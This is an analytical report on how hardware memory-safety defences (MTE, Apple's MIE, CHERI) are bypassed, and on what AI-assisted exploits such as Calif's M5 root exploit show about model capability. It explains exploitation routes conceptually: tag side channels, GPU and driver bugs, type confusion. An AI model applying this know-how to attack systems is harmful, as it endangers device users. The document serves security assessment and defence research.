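These attacks worked at least 95% of the time, compared with about 6% for a blind guess. Kim and colleagues left linear overflows against odd and even tags out of the table because the attack would always fail. The attacker can learn both tags, but they will never be equal. The same setting made the attack on freed memory about 40% faster, because with half as many possible tags, the right one comes up sooner. A defender therefore has to choose which kind of bug to protect against more strongly.

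The researchers tested these attacks under favourable conditions. They planted the bugs themselves and added functions that let their JavaScript allocate, find and free objects at will. In Chromium, they could not clear the cache reliably enough from JavaScript, so they used a processor instruction instead. In the kernel, they got only one suitable piece of code to work, in the sound timer, and only after removing an early exit from it. Several other candidates gave no measurable signal. Kim showed a more realistic case at Black Hat in *Bypassing ARM's Memory Tagging Extension with a Side-Channel Attack*, where an exploit for a real 2023 overflow in a video library that Chrome uses failed against MTE on its own but succeeded with the leaked tags. The browser result is therefore quite strong evidence, while the kernel result mostly points to a risk from code that somebody might write later.

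### Responses and proposed fixes

The team reported the problem to Arm in November 2023, and Arm disclosed it the next month. According to Kim, Arm held that tags are not secret, so leaking them is not a vulnerability. Arm still recommended that chip designers fix the leak, and expected the fix to be cheap. Its position is defensible for the architecture, which lets software assign tags in any way. But it does little to help Scudo or Chrome's allocator, which assign tags at random so that attackers won't know them.

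Google's Android team accepted the leak as a hardware flaw in the Pixel 8 and paid a bounty, but maintained that MTE was still strong against attackers who get few attempts, such as those using malicious messages or Bluetooth. Google's V8 team decided not to fix its part because it had never designed the V8 sandbox to keep memory contents secret. It also had no plans to use MTE in the process that displays web pages, because of leaks like this one. Both teams' positions agreed with Brand's table about where tagging helps.

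To remove the leak, Kim and colleagues want processors to behave the same way whether a speculative check matches or not. Barriers in vulnerable code can also stop the processor running ahead, but Kim and colleagues expect them to slow a browser too much.

A more recent hardware proposal, *SpecASan* (Ganjisaffar, Koruyeh and colleagues, 2025), uses tags to stop Spectre-type theft of data. The processor would hold back any speculative access with a mismatched tag until it knows whether the speculation was right. In simulations this slowed single-threaded programs by 1.8% and multi-threaded ones by 2.5%. The design doesn't fix TikTag, because it explicitly excludes attacks that leak the tags themselves, and it might make those attacks easier. Brand had warned that a processor that waits for the tag check during speculation would give attackers a clearer signal, and SpecASan waits only when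 the tags differ. Ganjisaffar and colleagues reply that software can assign tags in a fixed pattern that protects memory even when the attacker knows it. An odd-even pattern does that for linear overflows, but neither it nor anything else in the TikTag experiments did so for freed memory.

### Memory that the tags don't protect

An attacker can also reach memory through routes that bypass tag checks. Brand listed several of these for the Linux kernel in the last part of the series. One uses a tag value that the kernel treats as valid everywhere, because it sometimes has to build a usable pointer from a bare physical address. Another uses a device that reads and writes physical memory directly, such as a graphics processor (GPU).

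A researcher at GitHub's Security Lab then found a bug of this second sort. *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8* (2024) describes CVE-2023-6241, a logic bug in the driver for Arm's Mali GPU. The driver keeps one record of the memory pages in a region and another of the pages that the GPU can access. Under the right timing, the two records stopped matching. The driver then freed some pages but left the GPU with access to them, and the system reused those pages for the tables that control which memory the GPU can access. A malicious app could use the GPU to rewrite these tables and then change the kernel's code.

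The exploit needed no step aimed at MTE because each record was valid on its own and the GPU accessed physical addresses directly, without using a tagged pointer. The researcher confirmed that the exploit worked with kernel tagging on.

GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* covers a second bug in the same driver, which the same researcher reported in December 2024 and Arm fixed in May 2025. This time the driver freed pages that were still mapped into the malicious app's address space, so the app could access them without using the GPU. This situation is more common, but it is less clear why MTE didn't detect the access. The researcher first suspected the driver's private memory pool, because pages in it never return to the kernel allocator that would retag them. But MTE still didn't detect the access when the exploit did return the pages to the allocator. The researcher's tentative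 best guess was that the driver had put the pages directly into the app's page table, so the kernel never used its own pointer to reach them.

PAC had lasted about 100 days before Azad reported a bypass. MTE did not last longer, even though it acts at the first bad access. Arm received reports of both TikTag and the first Mali bug in November 2023, the month after the Pixel 8 came out. The comparison is a little unfair to MTE, because TikTag is useless without a separate memory bug and the Mali bug would have been just as serious without MTE. The Mali bug still matters for forecasting, because an attacker who already knows of a suitable driver bug may need no new work when tagging arrives.

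### Where Android uses tagging

Google has never turned MTE on by default in the Pixel's standard software. Android Developers lists 13 supported phones, from the Pixel 8 to the Pixel 10a, but each app has to opt in. GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android for Pixel phones, began using MTE across the system in October 2023. Its developers note in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that Android 16 turns MTE on for a few system processes if the user chooses Advanced Protection, a high-security mode.

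Slower performance may partly explain Google's caution, though the company hasn't said so. Notebookcheck's *Leaked documents show Google planned and then cut a key Pixel 11 feature* reports measurements by researchers at two American universities, Google and the chipmaker Ampere. Synchronous checking slowed the Pixel 8 by a factor of 6.64 in the worst benchmark, whereas Apple's M5 and Ampere's server chip lost 2–3% of their performance on average and 10% at worst. The slowdown evidently depends on how well the chip's designers implement tagging.

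The Pixel 11 went on sale in August 2026 without MTE support. GrapheneOS's developers concluded that the hardware was almost certainly missing and told people not to buy the phone. In early September, Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (2026) reported that the developers had since found it. Google enabled MTE in the December update. *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that standard Android currently uses MTE for a small part of the system under Advanced Protection, while GrapheneOS uses it by default for the entire kernel and nearly every core process and leaves it optional for most third-party apps.

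An AI assessment that reports a successful exploit "on a Pixel with MTE" is ambiguous, because the attacked process may have had synchronous checks, asynchronous checks or none. The odd-even setting also determines whether a linear overflow can succeed.

### Skills that work against tagging

Tagging makes it far less useful to turn a heap overflow into control of the neighbouring object, a standard early step on conventional targets. Arranging objects on the heap is still useful, but the attacker now has to get an object with the right tag into the right place, which requires learning the tags.

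One way to learn a memory tag is to leak a pointer, which contains the tag. This is close to the address leak that attackers already need against ASLR, except that the leak itself must not trip a tag check. Timing attacks like TikTag require experiments on the actual chip and a working knowledge of speculative execution. Kim and colleagues automated part of this work with a program that generated random instruction sequences and compared the cache after right and wrong tag guesses. It found new variants of their first leak within one to two hours. Adapting such a leak to a browser or kernel took much more manual effort, and in the kernel it mostly failed.

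The Mali exploits needed no timing measurements and no tags. The researcher had to understand a large driver well enough to see that two of its records could disagree, and to know which parts of the phone reach memory without a tag check. A model could be good at this and poor at building heap exploits, or the other way round. It would also need to start from a malicious app on the phone. Neither the Mali route nor TikTag is available against a remote target such as a messaging app, where the attacker can't run code or time the processor. A high score on local exploits would therefore be weak evidence that a model could succeed against remote targets.

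## Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement and the M5 kernel exploit

Apple considered using Arm's original memory tagging as a live defence, found weaknesses it would not accept, and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, which Arm released in 2022. Apple announced the result, Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), in September 2025 (TidBITS, *Memory Integrity Enforcement Bolsters iPhone Security*, 2025). MIE combines the enhanced tagging with hardened memory allocators and measures to keep the tags secret. All iPhone 17 models and Macs with the M5 chip have it. In May 2026 the security company Calif announced that an ordinary user could still take full control of an M5 Mac. Its staff had built the exploit in under a week with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

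### Allocators first, tags second

The attack on the chat server required a session record to sit directly after a name buffer in memory. Apple's allocators make this difficult because they group objects by type, meaning what the program uses them for, and keep different groups on different pages of memory. An oversized name would mostly overwrite other names, and message text would be unlikely to land in a freed session record's memory. Apple introduced the kernel's version of this allocator in iOS 15 and a version for ordinary programs in iOS 17, so older iPhones have this part of MIE without the tags.

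The allocators can only separate whole pages, which are 16 KB on iOS, and one page may hold many small objects from the same group. This means they can't stop one session record from overflowing into the next. MIE tags only the smaller objects that the allocators can't protect, which reduces the number of checks enough to run them synchronously all the time. The protection covers the kernel and over 70 system processes, and other developers can turn tagging on for their own apps.

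The original version of tagging also did not check accesses to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could use an overflow in a tagged object to change that memory. In the enhanced version, accessing untagged memory from a tagged region requires that region's tag.

Apple's designers treated the tags as secrets, whereas Arm had told the TikTag researchers that they were not. They closed three ways of learning or predicting a tag:

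- Tag values can't influence speculative execution, which removes the timing signal that TikTag used on the Pixel 8.
- The system often reseeds the random generator that picks the tags.
- A new mitigation limits what Spectre-type leaks can reach. According to Apple, an attacker would typically need 25 or more such leaks for a better than 95% chance of a working exploit, unless one of them is related to the bug itself.

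If the leaks in that last estimate were independent and equally useful, each would have roughly an 11% chance of being enough. Apple also protects the stored tags with a separate monitor that is meant to keep working even after an attacker has compromised the kernel. The kernel checks tags when it accesses memory for an app, whereas Linux once let programs keep running after guessing a tag wrong in this situation.

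### Apple's test against earlier attacks

Apple's attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulation and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple devices. Because those chains were older than MIE and attackers would adapt, the team also picked the recent vulnerabilities it thought most likely to survive MIE and listed every way to exploit them.

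Apple could not rebuild any of the old exploit chains, even with substantial effort. It published a chart showing which steps in six of them the allocators, the tags or both would block. MIE stopped the attacks early, when the attacker had little control, and substituting new bugs did not make the chains work again. This would be a big change from Coruna and DarkSword, the iPhone exploit kits whose developers replaced one browser bug with another and kept the same PAC bypass. Apple argues that under MIE, breaking one step often makes most of the chain useless, so the attacker has to start again with new bugs.

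Apple says that some bugs survive, for example an overflow that stays inside a single object. It calls such bugs extremely rare and says even fewer would lead to a complete exploit. The other remaining effects were too unreliable to be useful.

Apple built the system it tested, and it gives no figures for the number of recent vulnerabilities or the hours spent on each. But its team members knew the design better than any outside attacker could, so their failure to rebuild the chains is decent evidence that MIE stops attacks of that kind. It is much weaker evidence about bugs the team didn't think to try.

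There is little evidence from outside Apple that MIE made attacks harder. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* reports that the company's forensic data-extraction software works on devices with older chips but fails on those with A19 and M5 chips. ElcomSoft credits the new hardware's security features and considers MIE the most important change. There was also a long wait for a jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on what an iPhone can run. TechSpot's *A jailbreak for iOS 26 is finally here, 326 days after launch* describes a public tool, released in August 2026, that supports iOS 26 only on A12 and A13 chips. However, the A14 to A18 chips don't have MIE either, so other defences must explain much of the delay.

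### Root on an M5 Mac

Calif's staff had been exploring how AI could help them write exploits that still work under memory tagging. Bruce Dang found the two bugs on 25 April 2026, by accident according to the company. Dion Blazakis joined Calif two days later, Josh Maine built the tooling, and the exploit worked by 1 May.

The exploit ran on macOS 26.4.1, on a real M5 machine with MIE switched on in the kernel. The attacker starts as a local user without special rights, makes only normal system calls, and ends with a root shell, a command prompt with full control of the machine. Calif believes this was the first public macOS kernel exploit on hardware with MIE.

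Calif printed its 55-page report, delivered it to Apple by hand and promised to publish it in full once Apple had fixed the flaws. Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, published on 27 July, describes both bugs and says the fixes are in macOS 26.6. Calif planned to present the exploit at the Black Hat conference on 5 August and publish the full report afterwards. In mid-November its list of Apple research still didn't include the report, so there is no full written account of how the exploit gets from the two bugs to root access.

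Two other details could mislead readers about how the exploit works. A letter at the end of Calif's original post congratulates the team on extracting tags through a side channel, but it appears to be a reader's comment, and nothing in Calif's own account supports the claim. Apple also credited Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic's researchers, for a kernel bug that it fixed in macOS 26.5, a few days before the announcement. That bug was not part of this exploit chain, according to the security blog ironPeak, which analysed the fix.

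### Why the bugs could get past the tags

Both bugs are in the code that connects a Mac to remote file servers, and an attacker can trigger them only if the Mac connects to a malicious server. Neither is an overflow or a use-after-free, the two kinds of bug Apple uses to explain how tagging works.

The first is a type confusion. The Mac sends a request and keeps a small object for it. When the reply arrives, the kernel picks the object's type from a label in the reply, without checking what it had asked for. If a malicious server sends the wrong label, the kernel treats a number that the attacker can influence as a pointer. The kernel reads that number from its own object, within bounds and while the object is still live, so tagging can't detect that the number has been mistaken for a pointer. Separating types on the heap doesn't help either, because the object is on the stack and the confusion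 comes from the code that reads it.

The second bug is an uninitialised read. The kernel reserves a large buffer for data from the server, receives nothing, and still returns the whole buffer to the user, including whatever the memory held before. Here too, every access can stay inside a valid buffer. Tags show whether a pointer belongs to a piece of memory, but not whether the program has written anything there yet.

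Tagging could still have stopped a later step, because once the kernel uses the attacker's number as a pointer, an access to tagged memory needs the right tag. Leaked kernel memory may contain pointers with their tags, which could explain how the exploit passed these checks, but Calif has not confirmed this. The company says only that the two bugs together can give an attacker kernel read and write primitives.

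Calif calls its exploit a data-only attack, which explains how it avoids pointer authentication but not how it gets past the tags. The two bugs let the exploit reach and change data despite the tags.

Choosing which data to change takes some skill on a current Apple system. In the chat server, the administrator flag was in ordinary writable memory, but Apple has protected some of the kernel's equivalents. According to a timeline by the mobile security company iVerify, iOS 15 introduced kernel memory zones that can be written only once, and attackers then began targeting the tables that map physical memory. Apple strengthened the protection of those tables in iOS 17. An attacker with a write primitive therefore has to find security-relevant data that Apple has left writable, or another way to change the protected data. Calif reflects this in its challenge by telling entrants not to stop at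 kernel read and write.

### What the model did and what the experts did

According to Calif, Mythos Preview "helped identify the bugs and assisted throughout exploit development". The company says the model found the bugs quickly because they belong to known classes, and that once the model learns to attack a class of problem, it can attack nearly any problem in it. But MIE was new, and Calif says human expertise was needed because bypassing it autonomously "can be tricky".

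| Part of the work | Calif's account |
|---|---|
| Finding the bugs | Credited to Dang, and also to Mythos Preview, which found them quickly |
| Building the tooling | Credited to Maine |
| Developing the exploit | Mythos Preview assisted throughout |
| Getting past MIE | Needed human expertise |

Calif's account is too vague to turn into a score for the model. It doesn't say how many of the model's suggestions failed or which ideas for bypassing MIE came from a person. Nobody repeated the work without the model or without the experts. Calif also sells AI security services, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise what its experts and the model can do together. But its statement that the model had trouble with the new defence is more credible because the company is so enthusiastic about AI.

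*Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes an outside attempt at Calif's challenge. It was written by Suiche's own AI agent, which ran on the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agent was given the published type confusion and tried to get from a write primitive to root on an M5 Max running macOS 26.5.2. After five days, it had a verified arbitrary write, several ways to read kernel memory and nine of the random offsets that hide the kernel's location. Its attempt to gain higher privileges made the system unstable, and the agent also blamed an obstacle in its environment.

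Calif's team took about as long to go from finding the bugs to a polished exploit. The two efforts aren't directly comparable, because they used different models and the agent started with a bug that someone had already found and explained. Still, the agent built strong primitives under MIE and got stuck turning them into control of the machine. A test that stopped at arbitrary read and write would have counted this as nearly a full success.

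### Five days of work, six months on the market

MIE on Macs lasted about six months, since the first M5 Macs came out in October 2025, compared with 100 days for PAC.

| Defence | First devices on sale | First publicly known bypass | Time | What the attacker started with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC, iPhone | September 2018 | 30 December 2018 | 100 days | Kernel read and write |
| Tagging, Pixel 8 | October 2023 | Reports in November 2023 | About a month | Code running on the phone |
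| MIE, Mac | October 2025 | 1 May 2026 | About six months | A local account |
| MIE, iPhone | September 2025 | 16 October 2026 | About 13 months | A malicious PDF |

The dates make MIE look stronger than PAC, but the attackers' starting points suggest the opposite. Azad already had kernel access when he bypassed PAC, whereas Calif's team got past MIE from an ordinary local account. Calif's team also had a frontier AI model, which Azad didn't. Better tools should shorten the time it takes to bypass any defence, so MIE may be stronger than the dates alone suggest. It is also hard to know how many capable people were trying to break each defence.

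The five days measure how quickly a prepared team turned two suitable bugs into an exploit. They exclude any search for bugs that turned out to be useless under MIE, and the time the team spent learning about Apple's defences. In the weeks before the discovery, Calif had already published work on an autonomous analysis of another Apple kernel bug and on an iPhone browser exploit that Claude helped take apart.

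### Attacks on iPhones

The Mac exploit did not show whether MIE would hold on iPhones against an attacker with no account on the device. At the Hexacon conference in Paris on 16 October 2026, Calif demonstrated several attacks that broke into iPhones, including a one-click attack through Signal and another through iMessage. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that the attack uses a series of flaws in iOS 27.0.1 and arrives as a PDF. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes it as the first jailbreak since iOS 9 to survive a restart, reports that it was shown on an iPhone 18 Pro, and hints that AI helped.

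A week later, Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the new iPhone Duo on the day the phone went on sale. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reports that Calif would not release a public tool and that Apple was fixing the flaws in iOS 27.2.

On 3 November the team attacked an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional setting for people at high risk, such as journalists and politicians. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (Rechsteiner, 2026) reports that the malicious PDF came through AirDrop, Apple's nearby file-sharing feature. The next day, AppleInsider's *Apple's Lockdown Mode thwarted by a new persistent iPhone jailbreak* (2026) reported that the compromise also survived an update to iOS 27.2. The update therefore did not clean a phone the attackers already controlled, but this doesn't show that they could break into one already running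 iOS 27.2.

iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* says the jailbreak gets past MIE. This is true in the sense that the attack succeeded on phones with MIE, but Calif has promised the details only "in due time". The attackers may have corrupted memory despite the tags, used flaws that tags don't cover, or done both at different stages. FORCEDENTRY, the earlier iMessage attack, also began with a malicious file, and its developers escaped the sandbox using only logic bugs. An assessor can count the iPhone demonstrations as successes against the whole phone, but can't yet use them to say which part of MIE failed.

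### Did MIE fail?

There is a simple case that MIE failed. Apple spent five years on it, and Calif, a small company, turned two bugs into a root exploit in less than a week. Apple had dismissed the remaining memory-corruption effects as unreliable, yet Calif calls its exploit polished. Within six months, Calif was also breaking into iPhones through a PDF.

The alternative reading is that MIE forced the attackers to find rarer bugs and settle for a narrower attack. The Mac case fits this quite well, because Calif's team didn't use an ordinary heap overflow or a stale pointer, and its attack required a local account and a malicious file server. Calif calls this pair of bugs especially powerful, though not uniquely so, and says MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof".

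It is less clear how rare such bugs are. Jacobs and colleagues put uninitialised reads at about a tenth of recent zero-days, so one of Calif's two bugs belongs to a fairly common class. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July 2026. If the two in this chain were among them, they were about 5% of the total, but Calif hasn't said how many of the others would also work under MIE.

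The number of bugs an attacker finds matters as much as the share that survives MIE. An attacker who finds *N* bugs, of which a fraction *p* are usable under MIE, has about *Np* to work with. If MIE cuts *p* to a tenth and AI increases *N* tenfold, the attacker has as many usable bugs as before. Calif similarly argues that AI systems will inevitably find some bugs powerful enough to survive MIE. Apple's test couldn't capture this effect because it measured what an attacker could do with a given set of bugs.

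The evidence on the Mac exploit favours the second reading. MIE appears to have blocked many of the usual attack routes, and the successful attack used bugs that tagging wasn't designed to catch. The iPhone demonstrations weaken the claim that only a narrow local attack remains, although outsiders can't tell how unusual the bugs were without the details.

Attackers may also find easier ways into the same machines. Constantin (2026), in *The macOS Screen Sharing flaw took an AI four hours to crack*, reports that an AI agent built a working exploit for a flaw in the Mac's remote-viewing feature in four hours. By mid-August, criminals were using the flaw. The difference between four hours and five days is a crude measure of how much harder MIE makes an attack, because the two attacks had different starting points and goals. But a model that is good at exploiting flaws like this one could do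 a lot of damage to Macs without being able to bypass MIE.

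## CHERI on a web server with planted bugs

CHERI's checks don't depend on luck or on keeping tags secret, as memory tagging partly does. Every pointer is a capability, which carries its own bounds and permissions and which the hardware stops programs from forging. One researcher tested how this affects ordinary bugs by running a web server full of planted vulnerabilities, built for a US government AI contest, on CHERI hardware.

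### What a capability contains

On a 64-bit machine a capability takes up 128 bits, twice the size of a normal pointer. Watson, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *CHERI C/C++ Programming Guide*, describe its parts:

- the address it points to
- bounds, the lowest and highest addresses it can access
- permissions, such as reading, writing or running code
- an object type, which shows whether the capability is sealed
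- a validity tag, a single extra bit that the processor keeps where programs can't address it

The validity tag records only whether the other 128 bits are a genuine capability. It is unrelated to the 4-bit tags of memory tagging.

With CHERI, the attack on the chat server goes like this:

1. When the machine starts, the processor gives the firmware capabilities that cover all of memory. The firmware, the operating system and the server each derive narrower ones from those they receive. Bounds and permissions can shrink at each step but never grow.
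2. The allocator reserves 32 bytes for a display name and gives the server a capability with bounds of exactly 32 bytes.
3. The server copies in an oversized name. The 33rd byte is out of bounds, so the processor raises an exception before the write happens, and the server crashes.
4. Suppose the attacker has some other bug that does write into a session record. If they overwrite even one byte of the pointer to the reply function, the processor clears its validity tag, and the next reply causes a fault.

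CHERI systems can also seal pointers to code. A program can jump to a sealed code pointer but can't change it or read through it, so an attacker who obtains a genuine one can't adjust it to point a few instructions later.

In the CTSRD-CHERI project's documentation, *Architectural rules for capability use* reports machine-checked proofs that these rules hold for CHERI-MIPS, an early version of the design. The administrator flag, though, is plain data with no validity tag, so CHERI protects it only by keeping stray pointers away from it.

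Microsoft's *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA* examines how CHERI limits attackers. A leaked address no longer helps an attacker corrupt pointers, because the attacker can't turn a number into a pointer. A general read or write primitive would need a capability that spans all of memory, which an allocator doesn't need to provide. Attackers can still copy a genuine capability from one place to another and steal secrets that aren't addresses.

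### Quarantine and revocation

Bounds do nothing about stale pointers. A capability has no record of whether its object still exists, as *CHERI-D Reincarnate* (2026) points out, so it stays valid after the program frees the memory. CHERI systems handle this with revocation, which invalidates old pointers to freed memory before the allocator reuses that memory. CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, does this for the heaps of ordinary programs. If the chat server frees a session record at logout, the following happens:

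1. The allocator puts the record's memory in quarantine instead of making it available again. It also marks the memory in a bitmap that has one bit for every 16 bytes.
2. Quarantined memory builds up until it reaches a threshold, typically 25% of the heap according to *CHERI-D* (2026).
3. The kernel then sweeps through everywhere a pointer could be. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) lists registers, the stack, the heap, global data and kernel memory. It clears the validity tag of every capability that points to marked memory.
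4. Only after a complete sweep can the allocator reuse the record's memory.

The sweep can tell pointers from other data because only capabilities have a validity tag. In the current version, *Cornucopia Reloaded* (Filardo, Gutstein and colleagues, 2024), the program keeps running during a sweep. If it loads a capability from a page the kernel hasn't yet checked, the processor traps.

A stale pointer still works until the sweep. That may not be long on a busy server, but a quiet one could take a long time to fill a quarter of its heap with freed memory. Tagging with Android's standard allocator has almost the opposite weakness, because it catches an immediate stale access but can miss a later one, which CHERI reliably blocks. The later access matters more for most exploits because it lets an attacker swap in an object of their own.

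*FRESCO* (2026) describes PICASSO, one of several research designs intended to improve on quarantine. In PICASSO, the processor checks on each access whether the pointer's original allocation is still valid, so freed memory doesn't need to wait in quarantine. The web-server test used the older quarantine scheme included in CheriBSD.

### Porting the contest's Nginx

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) call it the largest competition so far for autonomous systems that find and fix vulnerabilities. The organisers planted bugs in real open-source programs, basing most of the bugs on past vulnerabilities and common programming mistakes. One of the programs was Nginx, a widely used web server.

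A researcher who blogs as roundofthree ported the contest's version of Nginx to CheriBSD on a Morello board, Arm's prototype CHERI computer. They worked alone, starting from an existing CHERI port of the normal Nginx. Robert Watson, one of CHERI's lead designers, reviewed the write-up, which is undated but has test logs from January and February 2025.

The port needed few changes. Roundofthree set Nginx's pointer size to 128 bits, replaced some integer types that held pointers, and fixed pointer calculations that didn't preserve where the pointer came from. Some structures needed stricter alignment, because a capability keeps its validity tag only when stored at a 16-byte boundary.

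Nginx takes big blocks of memory from the system and divides them up with its own allocator. Unless that allocator sets bounds on each piece, CHERI protects only the whole block, and an overflow from one piece into the next causes no fault. Roundofthree added these tighter bounds, which had a large effect on the results. Someone who only recompiled the server would have had a weaker defence and might not have noticed.

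Joly and Amar had found the same problem in JavaScriptCore, Safari's JavaScript engine. Its allocator gave objects bounds of 16 KB, so an out-of-bounds read worked on Morello as it did on Ubuntu. A development version later fixed this.

Some of the planted code worked only on Linux. Roundofthree rewrote the feature that records past connections but, to avoid adding new bugs, left out one that sends files in reverse. The omitted feature contained CPV12, the only one of the 14 released bugs they couldn't test.

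| Bug | Type of error | CHERI fault in the tested version? | What was left for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPV1–4, CPV8 | Heap overflow | Yes | Crashing the server |
| CPV14 | Overflow of a global variable | Yes | Crashing the server |
| CPV15 | Overflow inside one object | Yes, but short overflows need an extra compiler setting | Crashing the server, if the setting is on |
| CPV5, CPV13 | Use of an empty (null) pointer | Yes | Crashing the server, as without CHERI |
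| CPV9 | Use after free | No | Crashing the server through a null pointer |
| CPV10 | Double free (freeing the same memory twice) | No | Nothing found |
| CPV11 | Use after free | No | Reading details of the machine |
| CPV17 | Use after free, then double free | No | Nothing found |
| CPV12 | Heap overflow | Not tested | Unknown, though a fault is likely |

Nine of the 13 bugs caused a CHERI fault. Roundofthree counts all 13 as mitigated, but their definition includes bugs whose impact CHERI only reduces. It also includes the two null-pointer bugs, which would crash the server on any machine and are rarely exploitable. The other 11 mitigated bugs were seven overflows and four errors in handling freed memory, one of which still leaked information under CHERI.

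The CPV15 bug writes past the end of one field into the next field of the same object, which CHERI allows by default because every byte is within the object's bounds. The contest's input caused no crash on Morello, since the larger pointers had changed the object's layout. A longer input ran past the whole object and faulted. Roundofthree then rebuilt Nginx with a compiler setting that puts bounds on individual fields, and the contest's input faulted too. Without that setting, CHERI doesn't stop an attacker from overwriting plain data in the same object, such as a length or a permission flag, and neither does memory tagging.

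### Two bugs that nobody had listed

While running the ported server, roundofthree found two overflows that the contest's list of bugs didn't include.

In one, Nginx checks an email address and writes a terminating zero one byte past the end of its buffer. A normal address can trigger this, and roundofthree noticed the bug when the server crashed on a harmless-looking request. On ordinary hardware, one stray zero often has no visible effect, although attackers have turned such errors into powerful exploits. In the other, the server adds a header to its reply without having reserved space for it. Roundofthree suspects that the organisers introduced this bug by accident while planting CPV10.

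AddressSanitizer, the usual testing tool, had partly hidden the second overflow because it stops a program at the first memory error, which here was CPV10's double free. CheriBSD did not stop at the double free, so the server kept running until it accessed memory out of bounds. Roundofthree later added that at least one of the two overflows can lead to a control-flow hijack, presumably on a machine without CHERI.

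CHERI helped the server's operator by revealing two real bugs, but a user who sent an ordinary email address would now crash a process that might otherwise have kept working.

### An overflow that faults at once

CPV1 is in the same email check. Given a malformed email address, the code searches backwards through its buffer and doesn't stop at the beginning. The processor's log shows an attempted read one byte below the capability's lower bound. The read never happened, and CheriBSD ended the process with a protection error.

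Nginx can start a new worker process after a crash, but the attacker learns nothing by trying again. There is no tag or signature to guess, so the same request fails every time. The attacker can only keep crashing the server, which CHERI doesn't prevent.

### A use-after-free that does not fault

The result is different for CPV11. When Nginx starts, it creates a record of the machine's processor, memory and operating system, which it should show only if remote administration is on. If remote administration is off, Nginx frees the record but keeps a pointer to it, and a page that displays the record still uses that pointer.

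In a separate analysis, roundofthree tried to exploit the three use-after-free bugs on ordinary Ubuntu. The outcome depended heavily on the allocator:

| Bug | Ubuntu, standard allocator | Ubuntu, jemalloc | CheriBSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPV9 | Crash | Crash, or a process stuck in a loop | Crash |
| CPV11 | Crash | Leaked heap address | Leaked machine details, but no heap address |
| CPV17 | Crash | Code execution, with help from CPV11 | Ignored double free; newer versions abort |

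With jemalloc, an allocator built for speed, the attacker could get Nginx to store a new object where the old record had been. The page then printed part of the new object, including a heap address. By combining this leak with CPV17, the attacker could run their own code on the server.

CheriBSD also uses jemalloc, but adds a quarantine for freed memory. The old record's memory stays in quarantine and the stale pointer still works, so the page displays the machine's details and nothing faults. But the attacker can't put a new object there, because the kernel clears the stale pointer's validity tag before the allocator reuses the memory. This removes both the heap address leak and the route to code execution. CPV17 fails for the additional reason that CheriBSD's allocator ignores a second attempt to free memory already in quarantine. From CheriBSD 25.03, the allocator stops the program instead,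 a change that came out of roundofthree's work.

CHERI looks most useful in the comparison with jemalloc. With Ubuntu's standard allocator, roundofthree found nothing worse than a crash for any of the three bugs, so a test on that system alone would have shown almost no benefit from revocation.

Under CHERI, a program with a freed-memory bug can still leak useful information from a freed object, or make decisions based on its old data, if it reads the object before the next sweep. For example, if the chat server freed an administrator's session record at logout but kept using it, the flag in the quarantined record could still be set to "administrator", so the attacker wouldn't need to replace anything.

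### Why "no crash" and "not exploitable" differ

CHERI's designers guarantee that a pointer to one allocation never gives access to another, but not that every memory error causes a fault. CTSRD-CHERI's *Non-aliasing vs. trapping for memory safety* explains that CHERI's designers accepted some imprecision to keep pointers small and revocation fast. Large objects may have padding after them because the bounds are compressed, and an overflow into that padding can pass without a fault. So can a use of freed memory that is still in quarantine.

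So an attacker can crash the server and gain nothing else, as with CPV1, or obtain information without crashing it, as with CPV11. CPV17 doesn't crash the tested version either, but roundofthree found nothing an attacker could do with it. CPV9's crash isn't a CHERI fault, because the server follows a null pointer left in the freed object. A test that counted crashes as successes, as bug-finding contests tend to, would credit a model for CPV1 and miss the leak in CPV11.

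The evidence is stronger for the overflows than for the use-after-free bugs. Roundofthree ran each overflow trigger and checked the crash records, but based the "not exploitable" label for the use-after-free bugs on reading the code and finding no other way to use the stale pointer. Roundofthree invites corrections on this point, and a better attacker might find something they missed. Their claim that these bugs can cause only crashes unless the memory is reused is slightly too strong, given what CPV11 reveals.

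### Bugs the contest didn't include

This is one person's analysis of one program, and the contest's organisers chose the bugs to test whether AI systems could find and fix them. Ten of the 14 bugs were overflows or null pointers. None was a type confusion, an uninitialised read or a use of stack memory after its release, which are the kinds CHERI is weakest against, so the sample probably makes CHERI look more effective than it would be against a real attacker.

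Joly and Amar tested one of the missing kinds of bug. They planted a bug in JavaScriptCore that let a script keep using part of the stack after a function had released it, and used it to run a system command on CheriBSD. They moved genuine pointers around until the program used the wrong one, without forging any. Heap revocation would not have stopped them, because it doesn't cover stale pointers to the stack. CTSRD-CHERI's *Stack temporal safety* says that existing mechanisms are too slow to cover these pointers in general. Few attackers need to find and rearrange genuine pointers on conventional hardware, but this may be one of the more valuable skills on CHERI. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) also describes attacks that scavenge memory for leftover capabilities.

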